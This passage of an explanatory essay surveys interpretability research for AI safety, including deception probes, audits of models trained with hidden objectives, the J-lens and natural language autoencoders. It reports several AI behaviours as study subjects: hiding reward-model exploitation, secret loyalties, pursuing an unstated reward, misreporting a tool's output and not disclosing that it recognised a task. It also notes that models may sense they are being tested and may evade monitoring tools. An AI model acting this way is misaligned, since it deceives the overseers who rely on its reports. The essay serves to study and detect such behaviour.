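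An ordinary linear probe for harmful intent, which reads the whole activation, was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. No single item in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary could properly separate even the training examples. A probe that combined about twenty items could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on activations rebuilt from the dictionary, so the autoencoder had lost some information relevant to harmful intent. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

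Probes had an advantage in this test because the researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued later in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which is compatible with DeepMind's result. Later work on known concepts has mostly looked for weaknesses in probes. In January 2026, another Google DeepMind team reported that probes for detecting misuse in cyberattacks performed poorly on long inputs after training on short ones. Better designs and more varied training data helped, and Google used the findings in the probes it runs on Gemini.

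Deception is harder to detect than a harmful request, partly because it is probably much rarer. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested linear probes on situations in which a model deceives, for instance by concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. If a company used it on a million replies, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of those but also flag about 10,000 honest replies. A probe for truth can also give the opposite result when the context changes, as the Gemma conversations showed.

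### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. They trained the model on invented documents about biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

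Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the exercise shows that access matters, but not how much of the success came from looking inside the network.

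*AuditBench*, a benchmark from early 2026, allows a better comparison. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that need no access to the model's internals, especially ones that use another model to generate varied prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Models trained on synthetic documents were also easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues had used synthetic documents, so their model may have been a relatively easy case.

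In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the model from the 2025 exercise again. They gave AI auditors a tool that describes activations in English. These auditors found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than auditors with other tools, and could do so without the training data. This is stronger evidence that looking inside can help, at least with this one model.

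### Words that a model is ready to say

Several recent tools describe activations in words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked in Claude models for concepts that the models are ready to put into words if needed. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces from then on.

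Suppose we slightly change the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*. This changes the final layer's vector at that position and at later ones. For very small changes the relation is linear, and a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over many positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{for all } t' \ge t$$

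Multiplying the result by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers read an activation by ranking the tokens according to how strongly it points along their directions. Averaging across texts matters because a change might make the model say "spider" in a single text for a reason specific to that text.

The *J-space* is the set of vectors we can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the directions could add up to almost any vector, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

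For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

This alone doesn't show that the J-space is special, since directions outside it might have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found vectors for concepts by a different method, averaging activations from suitable prompts, and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They tried swapping each part in two tasks. In one, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step:

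| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer to the two-step question changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The concept vector's J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first task and about 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

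### What the J-space leaves out

At most 10% of the variance in the model's activations lies in the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo rather than Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Evidently the model also represented the language in some form that the swap didn't change.

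The character count used for line breaks is a sharper example. When the model continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

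The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and pick answers out of a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. This fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results the model would otherwise have to write down.

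The lens has other limitations. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without the relations between them, which is the problem Chalmers raised with "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". In the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether there is nothing there to read or the lens fails to read it.

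Readable words are also easy to overinterpret. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence, "bridge" appeared in the lens, followed by "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials with this kind of instruction and in none where the model was told to think about the concept. They acknowledge that the instruction itself might produce the word whether or not the model had failed, so "damn" may not express annoyance at failing, even though it sounds that way.

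Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), Neel Nanda says he is persuaded that models have a working memory of this kind and that the J-lens is an approximate way to read it. His team reproduced some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Its experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step, so that test gave no good evidence of an intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy.

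### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in whole paragraphs, whereas the J-lens gives a list of words. Anthropic explains that nobody can check these descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check them indirectly, using two copies of the model. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

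When the researchers began with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude. The descriptions then accounted for about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

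In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, made by a different method, supported this account.

### True translation or fluent invention?

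The descriptions also often contain false claims about the text. The verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle, which it didn't. Further training did not make such errors noticeably rarer.

The training objective does little to prevent this kind of error. Suppose the general topic of a text accounts for 70% of the variance in an activation and the name of a chronicle for 0.1%. The reconstructor can then rebuild the activation almost as well from a description with the right topic and the wrong chronicle as from one with both right. The wrong name may even help if it indicates that the text is about Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to establish whether any particular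 claim was true.

The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have developed a private code, in which the choice of words carried information that no human reader would notice. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

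Editing a description is a more direct test of whether it is true of the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

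That edit might only have made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this objection. The model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name odd numbers as the answer, so the description had probably captured something about the reward that the model was using.

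Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the input text were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing at only one. We can't assume that these rules of thumb hold for claims about the model's thoughts, because nobody can check those against a text.

One use of the method is to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, since it might then behave better than usual. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. It never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method found signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than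 1% of conversations with real users.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made test scenarios more realistic, and the measured awareness of being tested fell, as it should have. But the verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude. If an activation encodes "a bug report in the style of a well-known benchmark", the verbalizer may infer that this is a test even if the original model did not. Making the scenario more realistic would remove the clue for both, so it would help to check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

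### Can models report their own states?

Asking a model what it is thinking would be simpler than looking inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested how well this works by adding a concept's vector to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It almost never claimed to notice a thought when none had been injected. In the successful cases, the model reported an injected thought before it had written the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

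Gurnee and colleagues used a variant in which they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. Without injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected a J-lens direction while the model read the user's message, it named that concept in most trials. The J-space part of an independently found concept vector worked nearly as well, but the rest of the vector rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

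These experiments suggest that a model's reports can depend on its internal state, but the second one tested only whether the model could identify which concept was active. It could not test whether the model could tell that anything unusual had happened, because the reply always began with a claim to have detected something.

A model's reports about *how* it reached an answer are less trustworthy. In their commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. They compare this with people, who also invent explanations of their behaviour. The J-space might explain the pattern, since a model could report the concepts it holds there but not the processes that put them there.

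Reports of experience are also hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions, Claude's accounts of its own stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The vivid language therefore depends on something inside Claude that it also uses to describe imaginary people.

### Finding a fact and changing it

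Engineers usually want to know where a fault is so they can fix it there. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Their method, *causal tracing*, adds noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring one layer brings "Paris" back, that layer seems to carry the fact. Tracing pointed to feedforward parts in the middle layers, and in the case Chalmers discusses, an edit there made the model place the tower in Rome.

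Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing showed where to edit. For many facts, they measured the tracing effect at each layer of the model GPT-J and how well an edit at that layer worked, and found that the two were almost unrelated. Some layers were better to edit than others, but these were much the same layers regardless of the tracing results for a particular fact. Quanta Magazine's remark about editing a concept in the "wrong" place was based on this result.

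The residual stream helps explain how this can happen. Suppose layer 8 adds 3 to the score for "Paris". An edit at layer 5 that adds 5 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer but leave the old fact intact in layer 8.

So whether location matters may depend on the purpose of the edit. Phillip Guo and colleagues later tried to make models forget facts permanently. When they edited the parts that look up the fact, which they had identified by studying the mechanism, the edits held up better under a different question format, and it was harder to teach the model the fact again. Editing parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output worked less well. Hase and colleagues' finding is still a reason to be cautious about causal tracing, but it doesn't show that knowing the mechanism is useless for editing.

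Work on the J-space has led to another way to change a model. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. On a test of whether it presents invented material as real, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even without interruptions during the test. When the researchers removed 176 directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical", the score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model stayed at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked through those directions. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement, so the rest must have a different explanation.

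### Agents that do the interpreting

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits. The agent received the parts of a known circuit, proposed what each part did, designed experiments and revised its hypotheses. The researchers compared its conclusions with published human explanations of six circuits, including the one for indirect object identification.

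The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given one fixed set of results and asked for an answer straight away. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each part it examined. Haklay and colleagues point out that the comparison measures only whether the published conclusion was reached, not the quality of the experiments.

Some of the agent's knowledge didn't come from experiments. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run anything, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. It had never mentioned in its reports as an agent that it recognized the task. For another circuit, it could guess roughly the right algorithm from the task alone.

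The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell sharply. An agent that only recited what it remembered would not have got worse, so the results did affect its answers. But we can't tell from this test whether the agent would have found the same circuit if nobody had published it.

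The human answers were sometimes wrong too. One head in the model Pythia-160M had been labeled in published work as attending to the previous token. When the researchers tested it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagreed with this label would lose marks even though its answer was more accurate.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. They used this to score how well an agent had grouped heads. A positive score means that heads are more like those in their own group than those in other groups. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the human experts' groups scored 0.21, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The test can show that heads belong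 together, but not that the group's description is correct.

### Finding something and ruling it out

If a tool suggests that a model has faulty training data, someone can look for the data, and the tool's reliability no longer matters much. To show that a model has no hidden plan, however, we would have to know that the tools would have found one. Tools can miss information that a model is using. The J-lens, for example, showed no numbers at all while the model was using the character count to decide where to break its lines.

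The J-lens also ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words for the model from the 2025 auditing exercise, even when the user asked for 17 times 23. It never did so for a version without the hidden objective. This impressed Nanda, but he warns that artificial training can make a model think about its hidden objective all the time. A model that acquired one during ordinary training might think about it only when it mattered. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which words to count, while a real auditor would have had to pick them out of a list that included "assistant", "chat" and "prompt".

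In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda wrote that he thought interpretability would not be a highly reliable way to detect deception. He was answering the view that only looking inside a system could make us safe, because a deceptive one could fake good behaviour. He agreed that behaviour can mislead. But interpretability tools leave errors that nobody can explain and may always miss some features, and we rarely know the right answer well enough to measure how often they fail. A very capable system might also learn to avoid them. He concluded that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence.

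In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write that it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of relying on these methods.

Partial evidence can still be useful. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden plan, and a tool flags 60% of models with a plan and 10% of those without. A flagged model then has about a 6% chance of having a plan. If a second tool of the same quality also flags it, and the two tools' errors are independent, the chance rises to 27%, which would be a good reason to investigate further.

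If the second tool makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 6%. This is a concern with the J-lens and natural language autoencoders. Nanda thinks both tools gain some support from agreeing about whether a model suspects it is being tested, but he expects their results to be correlated because both rely on how the model represents words. Searching the training data or testing the model's behaviour would give more independent evidence.

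Finding nothing is also evidence, though weaker than we might hope. With the same numbers, if neither tool finds a plan and their errors are independent, the chance that there is one falls from 1% to 0.2%. But the 60% detection rate is our assumption. Researchers estimate such rates on models in which they have planted something, and a real plan may be harder to find. If a fifth of real plans leave no trace that any available tool can read, the chance of a plan never falls below about 0.2%, however many tools find nothing.
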